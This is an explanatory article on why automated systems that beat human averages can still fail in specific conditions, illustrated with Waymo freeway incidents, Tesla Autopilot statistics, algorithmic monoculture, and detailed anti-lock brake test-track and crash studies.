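# Automation that is safer than people on average but fails in particular conditions

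## What an average safety comparison can hide

In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo was reporting 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That month, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones.

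The two facts are consistent. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical test, so the 95% figure doesn't measure freeway performance. But both facts could be true even if Waymo had counted every mile. An automated system can do better than the average person overall and worse in particular conditions, and a single overall figure will not show this. The same problem occurs with anti-lock brakes, air bags, medical software and language models.

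A *condition* is a circumstance of use by which one can split the results: a road surface, the light, a type of crash, a group of patients, a kind of question. *Exposure* is the amount of use in a condition, counted in miles, cases or hours. The *conditional failure rate* is failures divided by exposure within one condition. The *average rate* is all failures divided by all exposure, and it is tied to the conditional rates by simple arithmetic:

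average rate = sum over conditions of (share of exposure × conditional failure rate)

The formula requires no assumptions about statistics or machines, because it comes from adding up the failures in each condition and dividing by total exposure. A condition that makes up 1% of exposure gets 1% of the weight, however high its failure rate, and a condition with no exposure gets none. For example, Waymo's large markets have no appreciable snowfall, so its crash rate and the human rate it is compared with provide little evidence about safety in snow.

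### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. People and a machine drive the same mix of roads, and every crash counts the same.

| Condition | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Machine crashes per million miles | Human crashes in 100 million miles | Machine crashes in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads | 90% | 4 | 1 | 360 | 90 |
| Wet roads | 9% | 8 | 4 | 72 | 36 |
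| Work zones | 1% | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| All roads | 100% | 4.42 | 1.86 | 442 | 186 |

The averages come straight from the formula:

human: 0.90 × 4 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 10 = 3.60 + 0.72 + 0.10 = 4.42

machine: 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.01 × 60 = 0.90 + 0.36 + 0.60 = 1.86

The machine has 58% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but six times as many in work zones. Work zones make up 1% of the miles driven, yet they account for almost a third of the machine's crashes (60 of 186), compared with about 2% of human drivers' crashes.

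The average is not wrong. If the only choice were between all-human and all-machine driving, the machine would save 256 crashes in every 100 million miles. But there is usually a third option, and the average gives no hint of it. Let people drive the work zones and the machine everything else, and the rate falls to 0.90 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 1.36, which is 69% below the human figure. The machine gives up 1% of its miles and the roads lose another 50 crashes. (This assumes that handing over costs nothing. A driver who takes the wheel at the first cone may well do worse than one who has been driving all along.)

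### Four problems behind one number

In the work zones, the machine is worse than people. Showing this requires comparing it with the human rate in work zones rather than the general human rate, because human rates also vary widely with conditions. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a Waymo study of police-reported crashes, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) found 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. A machine with a rate of 1.5 would be safer than human drivers in Atlanta but about twice as dangerous as those in Phoenix. They also note that the fatality rate across the United States in 2023 was 2.7 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

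The machine crashes four times as often on wet roads as on dry ones, but people crash even more often there than the machine does. If it were banned in the rain and people drove the same miles instead, crashes on wet roads would double, from 36 to 72 per 100 million miles of total driving. The machine's high crash rate on wet roads is a reason to improve it, but it is a reason to stop using it there only if the trips can wait for the road to dry.

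The average can also change while the rate in each condition stays the same. Suppose roadworks spread, replacing dry-road miles, until they make up a share *s* of all miles. The human rate becomes 4.36 + 6*s* and the machine's becomes 1.27 + 59*s*. The two rates are equal, at about 4.7, when *s* = 3.09/53, or about 5.8%. A company can cause such a shift by moving into a new city or onto a new type of road. Shifts outside the system under study can matter too. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that robotaxis exactly as safe as human-driven cars could still make travel more dangerous if they drew passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than either.

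An average can also hide who gets hurt. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, so pedestrians' share of the total would quadruple. In a milder version, total deaths fall but more emergency responders die at roadside crash scenes. In the worked example, if work-zone crashes mostly hit road workers, motorists become much safer while the workers face six times the danger.

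A machine can shift harm from one group to another even when it is safer than people in every condition. Suppose that one of the 8 human crashes per million wet miles hits a pedestrian, and that three of the machine's 4 do. The machine has then halved crashes on wet roads but tripled the number of pedestrians hit there. Seeing this requires splitting the crashes by victim as well as by road surface. Koopman and Widen conclude that a system should have to meet other constraints besides a lower total to be called safe. Even if one rejects that conclusion and holds that fewer deaths are always better, it still seems worth knowing who is killed.

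### When the mixes differ: Simpson's paradox

The comparison so far has assumed that people and the machine drive the same mix of roads. In real data they seldom do, and then either one can look safer on average even though it is less safe on every type of road. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

In another invented case, people and a machine each drive 10 million miles. People drive 3 million of theirs on freeways, with 6 crashes, and 7 million on streets, with 42. The machine drives 9 million on freeways, with 27 crashes, and 1 million on streets, with 8. The machine is worse on freeways (3 crashes per million miles against 2) and on streets (8 against 6), yet it has 35 crashes in total and people have 48. It looks safer because it does nearly all its driving on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. If it drove the same mix of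 roads as people, its rate would rise from 3.5 crashes per million miles to 6.5, above the human rate of 4.8.

Something similar happened with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures in which cars with Autopilot engaged went much further between crashes than Teslas driven with only the standard safety features on. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, put the average advantage at 43%. He also drew on a separate study of Teslas on the road, in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which he treated as freeways, compared with 30% of miles driven without Autopilot.

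Freeways are easier to drive on than other roads. In a large study that put recording equipment in ordinary people's cars, drivers had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, a ratio of 2.01. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas, used it to split each driving mode's average crash rate into freeway and non-freeway rates, and then reweighted those rates to match the mix of driving in that study, which was 28% freeway. For the first quarter of 2021, this raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles, while the rate without Autopilot rose only from 48.8 to 49.5. Over all eleven quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. In two quarters, both in 2019, its adjusted crash rate was slightly higher than the rate without it.

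This is good evidence that most of Autopilot's reported advantage came from the roads where it was used. It is much weaker evidence about Autopilot's safety on any particular type of road, because the 2.01 ratio comes from human drivers. If Autopilot were very safe on freeways and very dangerous on streets, the calculation would not show it. Showing it would require crash and mileage figures for each type of road, and Tesla published only miles per crash.

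### Why a machine's failures bunch together

Human drivers mostly fail for individual reasons, such as drinking, using a phone or sleeping badly. Automated cars in the same fleet share software, so if one car cannot interpret a scene, the others probably can't either. Koopman and Widen give the example of a system trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing. Every car using that system might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

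One effect is that the machine's crash rates in particular conditions can be extreme. In a narrow enough condition, a fleet of identical cars tends to get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, whereas a group of human drivers would fall somewhere in between. The 60 crashes per million work-zone miles in the worked example might be an average of 5 per million in nine-tenths of work zones and 555 in the remaining tenth, where the cones are arranged in an unfamiliar way. The machine would then be safer than people in most work zones, and its fault would be narrower and far more severe than the average for all work zones indicates.

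The failures can also bunch in time. Suppose a thousand drivers a day pass a confusing lane closure and each has a 1% chance of driving into it. If their mistakes are independent, about ten drive into it on a typical day, and hardly ever more than twenty. Now suppose the traffic is a thousand identical cars whose software misreads the scene on one day in a hundred, perhaps because of the angle of the sun. All thousand drive into the closure on that day, and none do on the other 99. The average is ten a day in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a road crew.

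Real cases of shared failure are less clear-cut. KQED reported that three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, in one of the incidents behind California's order. That is a small number, and human drivers also follow one another past a badly placed cone or pile up in fog. Nor does a shared failure require identical software. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco that people attributed to a concert in another part of the city overloading the mobile network.

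Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm across a whole field *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) observe in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that although an algorithm may be more accurate case by case, its universal use leaves everyone open to failing together in adverse conditions. In hiring or lending, an applicant whom the algorithm misjudges gets the same misjudgment everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this on standard fairness datasets in *Picking on the Same Person* and found that systems with shared training data reliably concentrated their bad outcomes on the same people. The results were mixed for systems built on a shared underlying model.

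Buying from several suppliers helps less than one might hope, because their systems can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. But random picking is an easy standard to exceed, because people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers.

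The same researchers simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75 to the twentieth power, or 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably a poor fit for the job.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. That argument does not apply to driving, where the number of crashes is not fixed. They also argue that a fault may be easier to find and remove when every outcome traces back to a single algorithm, and this does apply to driving. One software correction can repair a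 whole fleet, while nobody can retrain every human driver overnight. However, one bad update can also reach every car. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets after the California order, although by the company's account nobody had been hurt at the Highway 101 site and nothing had been hit. If cars in every city run the same software, a fault found near San Francisco is a reason to check all of them.

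## How anti-lock brakes work and why they stop later on gravel

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) release and reapply a car's brakes many times a second so that the wheels keep turning during a hard stop. Because of how tyres grip the ground, ABS usually stops a car sooner on pavement than a skilled driver can without it, but on loose gravel it stops the car later.

### Slip, grip and steering

When a driver brakes, the wheels turn more slowly than they would if they rolled freely at the car's speed. Engineers call this difference *slip* and, as in *Rubber friction on wet and dry road surfaces*, express it as a fraction of the car's speed:

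slip = (speed of car − rolling speed of wheel) / speed of car

Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1, or 100%, for a locked wheel, which slides without turning. Braking requires some slip, but past a certain point more slip reduces grip.

*NHTSA Light Vehicle ABS Performance Test Development* (Snyder, Jones and colleagues, 2005) reports how much grip a tyre loses when it locks. The tests were done for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The researchers towed a car tyre across dry asphalt at 40 km/h with 1,035 pounds of weight on it and braked it until it locked. The braking force peaked at 910 pounds, at 15% slip, and fell to about 680 pounds, a quarter less, once the tyre had locked. The coefficient of friction (μ), which is the braking force divided by the weight on the tyre, was 0.88 at the peak and 0.66 for the locked tyre.

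How much grip a tyre loses when it locks depends on the surface. A locked tyre kept about 67% of its peak friction on wet concrete but only 45% on wet Jennite, a coal-tar sealant used on test tracks to imitate badly worn roads.

Friction determines how far the car travels before it stops. On a level road the braking force is μ times the car's weight, and it has to use up all of the car's kinetic energy. Setting μmgd equal to ½mv² and cancelling the mass m gives the stopping distance:

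d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed when braking starts and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, the two friction values above give 45 metres at the peak and 60 metres with the wheels locked. The car with locked wheels would still be doing about 50 km/h as it passed the point where the other one had stopped. (This leaves out the driver's reaction time and treats friction as constant, although it rises somewhat as a car slows.)

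No real system keeps every tyre at peak friction. *Rubber friction and tire dynamics* (2010) simulated two ABS control methods, which achieved effective friction of 0.98 and 0.89 where the maximum was 1.10.

The driver also loses steering when the front wheels lock. A rolling tyre can push sideways, which turns the car and keeps its tail in line. Friction on a locked tyre acts only against the direction of the slide, so turning the front wheels has little effect. If only the front wheels lock, the car goes straight on, whereas it tends to spin if only the rear wheels lock. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995) gives the example of a truck that spins out in a bend when its front tyres reach 20% slip and its rear tyres lock. The sideways friction coefficient falls from 0.55 to 0.25 at the front and from 0.45 to 0.03 at the rear.

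### One control cycle

A driver without ABS can in principle hold the pedal just short of lock-up, but Snyder and colleagues found that a wheel goes from its best slip to fully locked in about a tenth of a second. The wheels may also have different amounts of grip, and the driver has one pedal for all four.

ABS works from the speed of the wheels. NHTSA's 1995 rule describes a typical cycle for the air brakes on heavy vehicles, and the hydraulic brakes in cars use similar logic:

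1. Sensors measure how fast the wheels are turning, and a computer uses these readings to estimate the speed of the vehicle.
2. The driver brakes too hard, and a wheel starts to slow faster than any vehicle could. This means that it is about to lock, so a valve releases pressure from its brake.
3. After a short lag the wheel stops slowing so sharply. The system holds the pressure steady for a set time while the road spins the wheel back up. If the wheel doesn't pick up speed in that time, as can happen on a very slippery surface, the system releases more pressure.
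4. Once the wheel is back near its best slip, the system reapplies the brake, first with a quick rise in pressure and then in small steps, until the wheel again begins to lock.

The cycle repeats until the car has almost stopped or the driver eases off the brake. The pressure never exceeds what the driver's pedal effort would produce.

The system infers the available grip from how the wheels slow down and speed up, rather than measuring the road itself, and the best thresholds vary by surface. *An Exploration-Exploitation Approach to Anti-lock Brake Systems* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a controller that aims for a single rate of wheel deceleration. A target that suits snow makes the car slide or brake too weakly on every other type of road the paper plots. Commercial systems combine several thresholds and adjust some of them during the stop, but manufacturers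 keep the details secret, so the practical way for outsiders to find out how a system behaves on a surface is to brake on it.

Early anti-lock brakes were mechanical. Dunlop's Maxaret, built around a small flywheel, spread through aviation in the early 1950s and cut aircraft stopping distances by up to 30% in wet or icy conditions. Mechanical versions for cars proved expensive and unreliable. Chrysler sold a computerised four-wheel system on its 1971 Imperial, and Mercedes-Benz offered one from Bosch in 1978. In the mid-1970s the American regulator, NHTSA, set braking rules that in effect required ABS on heavy trucks, but in 1978 a federal appeals court threw them out as "neither reasonable nor practicable" at the time they took effect. NHTSA issued a new requirement for trucks in 1995, after the technology had improved. A year later it put off a requirement for cars, partly because manufacturers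 were already adding ABS voluntarily. The European Union has required ABS on new cars since the early 2000s. The United States has done so since 2012 as part of its rule on electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a car from spinning.

### Nine vehicles on a test track

Early crash statistics showed much less benefit from ABS in cars than researchers had expected, and NHTSA wanted to know whether the brakes themselves performed badly in some conditions. Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, looked for conditions in which a vehicle did worse with ABS than without it. They tested nine vehicles from model years 1993 to 1997, from compact cars to sport utility vehicles, with ABS from eight manufacturers. A switch in the fuse box let them turn the system off.

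The tests used nine surfaces, including dry concrete, several kinds of wet and worn pavement, grass, and a two-inch bed of crushed limestone. There were eighteen stopping situations on these surfaces, involving straight stops, curves, sudden turns and lane changes. The vehicles were tested lightly laden, with just the driver and instruments, and fully laden, with sandbags up to the maximum rated weight.

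One professional test driver with 17 years' experience did all the braking. With ABS on, the driver always made a panic stop, stamping on the pedal with more than 150 pounds of force. With ABS off, the driver made either the same panic stop or a "best effort" stop, working the pedal to stop as short as possible while letting no more than one wheel per axle lock. The driver had six attempts at each best-effort stop and three at each ABS stop, and only the shortest distance counted. The extra attempts favoured the driver over ABS, as did knowing when each stop was coming. An ordinary person surprised by a stopped car would presumably do worse.

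ABS still won on average on every paved surface. These are the average changes in stopping distance with ABS on, compared with ABS off:

| Surface | Lightly laden | Fully laden |
|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete, straight | 9.8% shorter | 12.7% shorter |
| Wet asphalt, straight | 11.4% shorter | 17.2% shorter |
| Wet polished concrete, straight | 16.7% shorter | 23.1% shorter |
| Wet Jennite, straight | 17.6% shorter | 26.6% shorter |
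| Dry asphalt, curve | 11.9% shorter | 19.5% shorter |
| Wet Jennite, curve | 18.9% shorter | 32.4% shorter |
| Grass, straight | 7.1% longer | 6.9% shorter |
| Loose gravel, straight | 30.0% longer | 24.6% longer |

The driver did beat ABS on pavement a few times. With light loads, best-effort braking stopped one vehicle in a 9.2% shorter distance on wet Jennite and another in a 4.9% shorter distance on wet asphalt. The average ABS results on the dry asphalt curve were excellent, but they include one vehicle whose ABS stops were 22.5% longer than the driver's best effort when lightly laden and 11.4% longer when fully laden. During hard cornering, its ABS released the pressure in every brake channel and kept it very low for the first few seconds. This was the only vehicle whose system measured sideways acceleration, but Forkenbrock and colleagues left open whether that was the cause.

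Two vehicles also stopped in a shorter distance without ABS, one by as much as 29.3%, when one side of the lane was wet asphalt and the other was slick epoxy. But these were panic stops with locked wheels, and both vehicles swung nearly 3 metres out of the 3.7-metre lane. With ABS, the driver kept all nine vehicles under control, which would probably matter more than a shorter stop if there were oncoming traffic.

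On grass, ABS shortened stopping distances for seven of the nine fully laden vehicles but lengthened them for six of the eight lightly laden ones. Part of the fully laden advantage came from one vehicle that was tested on very wet grass with standing water in places. Excluding that vehicle reduces the average benefit from 6.9% to 4.0%.

On loose gravel, ABS lengthened stops for every vehicle at both loads. Across all the gravel tests, stops from 35 miles per hour averaged 27.2% longer with ABS. On gravel and grass, unlike on most of the pavement, the driver made only panic stops with ABS off, because the researchers didn't expect careful braking at such low speeds to mean much in practice. The 27.2% therefore compares ABS with a driver who stamps on the pedal and slides, which is poor technique on pavement but works well on gravel.

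### What a locked wheel does in loose material

On a hard road, the tyre grips a surface that stays in place, but gravel moves. A locked wheel digs into it and pushes up a pile of stones in front of the tyre, and the resistance of that pile helps slow the car. *A gravely unravelling*, an article in the off-road magazine Leisure Wheels, adds that a sliding tyre can scrape through the loose top layer to firmer ground. A turning wheel rolls over the stones and does much less of either. Locking the wheels on gravel therefore doesn't cause the drop in grip that ABS is designed to prevent, and each release of the brake reduces the stopping force.

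A tyre can dig into gravel only if the gravel has some depth. *Quantifying the Effects of Surface Debris on Vehicle Deceleration Rate and* (2006) reports 96 stops by four vehicles, with and without ABS, on roadway with and without a mixture of gravel and salt on it. The debris reduced the deceleration of every vehicle, presumably because tyres slide on stones scattered over a hard road and have little to dig into.

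A year before the NHTSA study appeared, Canadian researchers responded to a growing number of public complaints by testing six vehicles with ABS on a freshly graded gravel road in British Columbia (Macnabb, Ribarits and colleagues, 1998, *ABS Performance on Gravel Roads*). The drivers braked hard in a straight line from 50 km/h, at least three times with ABS on and three times with it off. Every vehicle braked better with ABS off.

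The difference varied widely between vehicles. ABS reduced deceleration by 10% in a Ford F-150 pickup, which had ABS only on its rear wheels, and by 38% in a Chevrolet Cavalier, a small car with ABS on all four. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to deceleration, so a 38% loss makes the stop about 60% longer. The Cavalier took about 25 metres to stop with ABS and 16 without it. The NHTSA average of 27.2% greatly understates the problem in that car, but Macnabb and colleagues caution against applying their figures to other models.

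The problem persisted after the 1990s. *Braking on Dry Pavement and Gravel With and Without ABS* (Bartlett and Wright, 2010) reports tests of four newer vehicles from three manufacturers, in which ABS was always less effective on gravel than locked wheels.

Deep snow should behave like gravel because it can also pile up in front of a tyre, and both Macnabb and colleagues and the NHTSA team group the two together. But none of these tests included snow. The Truth About Cars' *Disabling ABS to Drive in The Snow Is An 'Extremely Bad Idea'* (2016) explains that the wedge forms in material that gives way easily, while even a little traffic polishes snow into something harder. The gravel result is therefore a poor reason to switch ABS off on most ploughed or well-used winter roads.

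Locking the wheels can also slow a vehicle faster than ABS on a surface that is hard and very slippery. Snyder and colleagues tested five vehicles, each at two loads, on wet basalt tiles, which are nearly as slick as ice. ABS always slowed the vehicle faster than the testers could without locking a wheel, but locking all four wheels slowed it faster still in seven of the ten cases. A lightly loaded Toyota Corolla decelerated at 0.32 g with its wheels locked and 0.25 g with ABS. That gap is as large as the average one on gravel, even though there were no stones to pile up. A sliding tyre keeps about 81% of its peak friction on these tiles, so a controller that holds slip a little too low can easily lose more braking force than it gains by preventing lock-up.

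### Trading distance for steering

Forkenbrock and colleagues call the longer stops on gravel a design compromise. Engineers could let the wheels slip further before ABS activates, so the tyres dig further into the gravel. But the tyres would lose sideways grip, and the driver would lose some ability to steer while braking, which is one of the main reasons for having ABS. The same tradeoff exists on pavement. According to NHTSA's 1995 rule, a system that keeps slip below the point of peak braking force makes a vehicle more stable but also makes it stop later.

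They justify the compromise on the grounds that most passenger vehicles spend far more time on smooth pavement than on soft surfaces. Macnabb and colleagues reply, in effect, that the western United States and Canada have about as many kilometres of unpaved road as paved. The paved roads surely carry most of the traffic, so this doesn't overturn the argument for the average driver, though it does matter for a rancher who drives on gravel every day.

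The Canadian tests also cast some doubt on how much ABS improves stability on gravel. With it off, the vehicles didn't rotate appreciably even at 77 km/h. But those were straight stops on a clear road. A driver sliding towards a deer with locked wheels can't steer around it. ABS may make that possible, even though the car takes longer to stop, so whether ABS is better depends on whether there is room to steer around the obstacle.

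Macnabb and colleagues wanted ABS that detects the type of surface and brakes in the way that works best on it, including locking the wheels where that helps. Some manufacturers have moved in that direction. The crudest approach is a button that turns ABS off for off-road driving, but the driver then has to judge the surface and remember to turn ABS back on. A reader who commented on Hagerty's *Here's why you can't out-brake ABS*, and who reported having worked on chassis control systems, described an automatic version called "rough road detection". The system monitors small changes in wheel speed during normal driving. If the pattern indicates gravel, sand or loose dirt, it allows much more slip in a hard stop so that a wedge can form. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include stopping distances. A broken-up paved road might also produce a similar pattern, in which case the extra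 slip would reduce grip and steering control.

Sullivan and colleagues propose estimating the friction curve during the stop. Their controller sets each brake input both to slow the car and to gather information about the road. In simulations on dry, wet and snowy roads, it shortened stopping distances by up to 8.5% compared with an established method that also searches for the best slip. The curve is hardest to estimate on snow and ice, where it has no sharp peak.

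## What anti-lock brakes did to crashes, by road surface and crash type

Test-track results led engineers to expect that ABS would prevent crashes, especially on wet roads. On American roads, cars with ABS hit other vehicles less often when it was wet, but they also ran off the road more often. Among fatal crashes, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Estimating an effect without mileage

A conditional failure rate requires a measure of exposure. American crash files show that a car crashed on a wet road, but not how many miles cars of that model had driven on wet roads. Researchers get round this by using some of the crashes themselves to measure exposure. A car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind whatever brakes it has, and the more it is out in traffic, the more often this will happen. Such crashes form a *control group*. The crashes that brakes might prevent or cause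 form the *response group*. If ABS makes no difference, the ratio of response crashes to control crashes should be the same for cars with it and without it, so the effect is:

change with ABS = (response ÷ control, with ABS) / (response ÷ control, without ABS) − 1

Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, a study for NHTSA, applied this method to fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. He compared the first two model years of a car with ABS with the last two model years without it. Too few fatal crashes involved stationary cars, so his control group was all fatal multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads, where he had found that ABS made little difference. These are his counts for *run-off-road crashes*, in which a single car leaves the road and rolls over or hits something fixed, such as a tree:

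| | Without ABS | With ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 1,021 | 858 |
| Run-off-road crashes | 431 | 463 |
| Run-off-road ÷ control | 0.422 | 0.540 |

Run-off-road crashes increased by 28% relative to the control group (0.540 / 0.422). Their number rose by only 7%, but the control group indicates that the cars with ABS had about 16% less exposure.

The method assumes that ABS doesn't affect the control crashes. If ABS prevented some of them, the control group would shrink, and run-off-road crashes would seem to rise even if they hadn't. To explain the whole 28% increase this way, ABS would have to prevent 22% of fatal multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads. That is hard to believe, because ABS shortened panic stops on dry concrete by only 5% in NHTSA's tests at the time.

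The cars might also have changed in some other way when they got ABS, or newer cars might run off the road more because their drivers aren't used to them. To check, Kahane repeated the calculation with roughly similar models that had not switched to ABS in those years. Their run-off-road crashes rose by 1%.

### Opposite effects in the first years

In the same data, ABS reduced fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads by 24% and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and the like by 27%. Across all types of fatal crash, Kahane found a net reduction of 2%, which was not statistically significant.

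Police-reported crashes in Florida, Pennsylvania and Missouri, most of them not fatal, followed a similar pattern. On wet roads, cars with ABS ran into the back of another vehicle 39% less often. But they were hit from behind while moving 27% more often, presumably because the drivers following them couldn't stop as quickly. Multi-vehicle crashes of all types on wet roads fell by 14%, and run-off-road crashes on all surfaces rose by 19%.

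Earlier in 1994, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, had compared damage claims for cars with and without ABS and found little or no difference. Its data mixed all types of crash, so it could not have detected two effects that offset each other. (They also included many low-speed bumps that no braking system would affect.)

The balance also depends on where people drive. Kahane pointed out that ABS should do more good than harm in rainy states where most people live in cities, and more harm than good in dry, rural states, where rollovers and collisions with fixed objects account for most road deaths. The near-zero national figure may not have been accurate for either kind of state.

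### Thirteen more years of crashes

These results contributed to NHTSA's 1996 decision to put off requiring ABS on cars. Meanwhile, the agency, carmakers and insurers had begun a campaign to teach drivers to keep their foot hard on the brake pedal, with slogans such as "Stomp, stay, and steer". Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 found that the increase in run-off-road crashes had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant, and many in the field concluded that the problem had gone away.

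*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) called that conclusion premature. The estimated effects were still harmful but no longer statistically significant, partly because each study covered only two or three years of crashes. Its analysis for NHTSA covered 38,251 cars in fatal crashes from 1995 to 2007, about ten times as many as the 1994 analysis.

Kahane and Dang chose 60 car models in which the share of cars with ABS had changed sharply from one model year to the next, on average from 7% to 88%, and scaled up the results to represent a change from 0% to 100%. Their control group consisted of cars that were stopped, parked or moving very slowly, cars hit from behind, and cars that were not at fault in a collision on a dry road. For crashes of all severities, they used a national sample of police reports. These are the estimated changes in crashes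 for cars with ABS. An asterisk marks statistically significant results, and "slippery" means wet, snowy or icy.

| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, slippery roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, slippery roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | +1% | −6%* | −16%* |
| All run-off-road | +9%* | +34%* | +1% | +13% |
| Side of car hits fixed object | +30%* | +85%* | +20%* | +43%* |
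| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13%* | 0% | +8% | +8% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12%* | −17%* | −37%* |

Fatal run-off-road crashes increased by 9% with ABS, with a 90% confidence interval of 3% to 15%. On slippery roads, ABS had large effects in both directions. The interval for the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes there is 20% to 50%, while at-fault collisions fell by 37%, with an interval of 29% to 45%.

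Cars with ABS were less likely to crash than cars without it but about as likely to be in a fatal crash, mainly because the mix of crash types differs between fatal crashes and all crashes. Run-off-road crashes make up about a quarter of the fatal crashes in the study but 9% of crashes of all severities. The increase in these crashes with ABS therefore cancels the benefits among fatal crashes, while among all crashes the large fall in collisions with other vehicles easily outweighs it.

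The 9% figure depends on a correction for air bags, which many models got at about the same time as ABS. If air bags save everyone in a frontal crash, the crash never enters the fatal-crash file, so without the correction, some of the benefit of air bags would be counted as a benefit of ABS. Kahane and Dang therefore gave extra weight to some crashes of cars with air bags. For example, they gave a weight of 1.33 to a head-on impact that killed only a belted driver, because they estimated that air bags prevent a quarter of such deaths.

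Without the correction, their counts give an increase in fatal run-off-road crashes of less than 5% on all roads and about 30% on slippery roads, so of the two increases, only the overall one is rather uncertain. The correction also barely changes the result for crashes in which the side of the car hits a fixed object, because the study assumed that frontal air bags have no effect in them.

Some Chrysler and General Motors models provide another check because they lost ABS as standard equipment in later years. If newer cars generally ran off the road more often, that would make ABS look better in these models. Yet the older versions, which were more likely to have ABS, had 22% more fatal run-off-road crashes on slippery roads. They also had 18% more at-fault fatal collisions on slippery roads, whereas the other three groups of cars had fewer with ABS.

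### Why gravel does not explain it

ABS lengthens stops on gravel, but that cannot explain crashes on wet pavement. About four-fifths of the fatal response-group crashes on slippery roads happened on wet roads rather than snowy or icy ones. ABS had also looked best on wet pavement in track tests. Kahane and Dang report that NHTSA made 494 straight panic stops with ABS on various surfaces between 1988 and 1991, and no vehicle swung out of line. With ABS off, vehicles swung out in 72 of 88 stops on wet Jennite, a slick track sealant, and turned more than 45 degrees in 11 of them.

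There is a subtler version of the gravel explanation. Kahane suggested that a car which has already left the road might take longer to stop on the loose ground beside it. His crash data couldn't test this. It may well account for some crashes, but roadside gravel is loose in dry weather too, and in the 2009 study fatal run-off-road crashes on dry roads rose by only 4%, which was not significant. (In the 1994 study the increase had been about as large on dry roads as on wet ones, so this argument relies on the later and much larger dataset.)

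### Pedals and steering wheels

NHTSA spent several years testing other explanations. The simplest was that drivers used the brakes wrongly. When ABS activates, the pedal vibrates and the system makes a noise, which may startle a driver into releasing the brake. Drivers who learned on older cars may also pump the pedal, which defeats the system. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) summarises a telephone survey for NHTSA in which many drivers didn't know what ABS did or whether their car had it, and often misread the feedback from the pedal.

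The timing fits this explanation. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% before the campaign to educate drivers and 9% in the years after it began. Kahane and Dang found similar increases in older and newer cars during the later period, which suggests that the drivers had improved rather than the brakes.

Misuse doesn't explain why ABS would be worse than ordinary brakes. Kahane argued that a driver who pumps the pedal loses most of the benefit of ABS, so the effect should be near zero. The same mistake should reduce the benefit in collisions with other vehicles. Yet drivers' at-fault collisions on slippery roads fell by 37%, so it is hard to believe that they were generally failing to press the pedal.

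Another explanation is that drivers steered off the road. If a frightened driver brakes hard and turns the wheel sharply, a car without ABS slides straight ahead, while a car with ABS turns, perhaps into a ditch. NHTSA tested this explanation in a driving simulator and on wet and dry test tracks by confronting drivers with a sudden obstruction at an intersection. Mazzae and colleagues report that drivers did brake and steer, and some steered too much, but few left the road. On wet pavement, ABS significantly reduced crashes.

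These experiments are evidence against the idea that ABS commonly causes drivers to swerve off the road when avoiding another car. They provide less evidence about drivers who enter a wet bend too fast and brake halfway round it.

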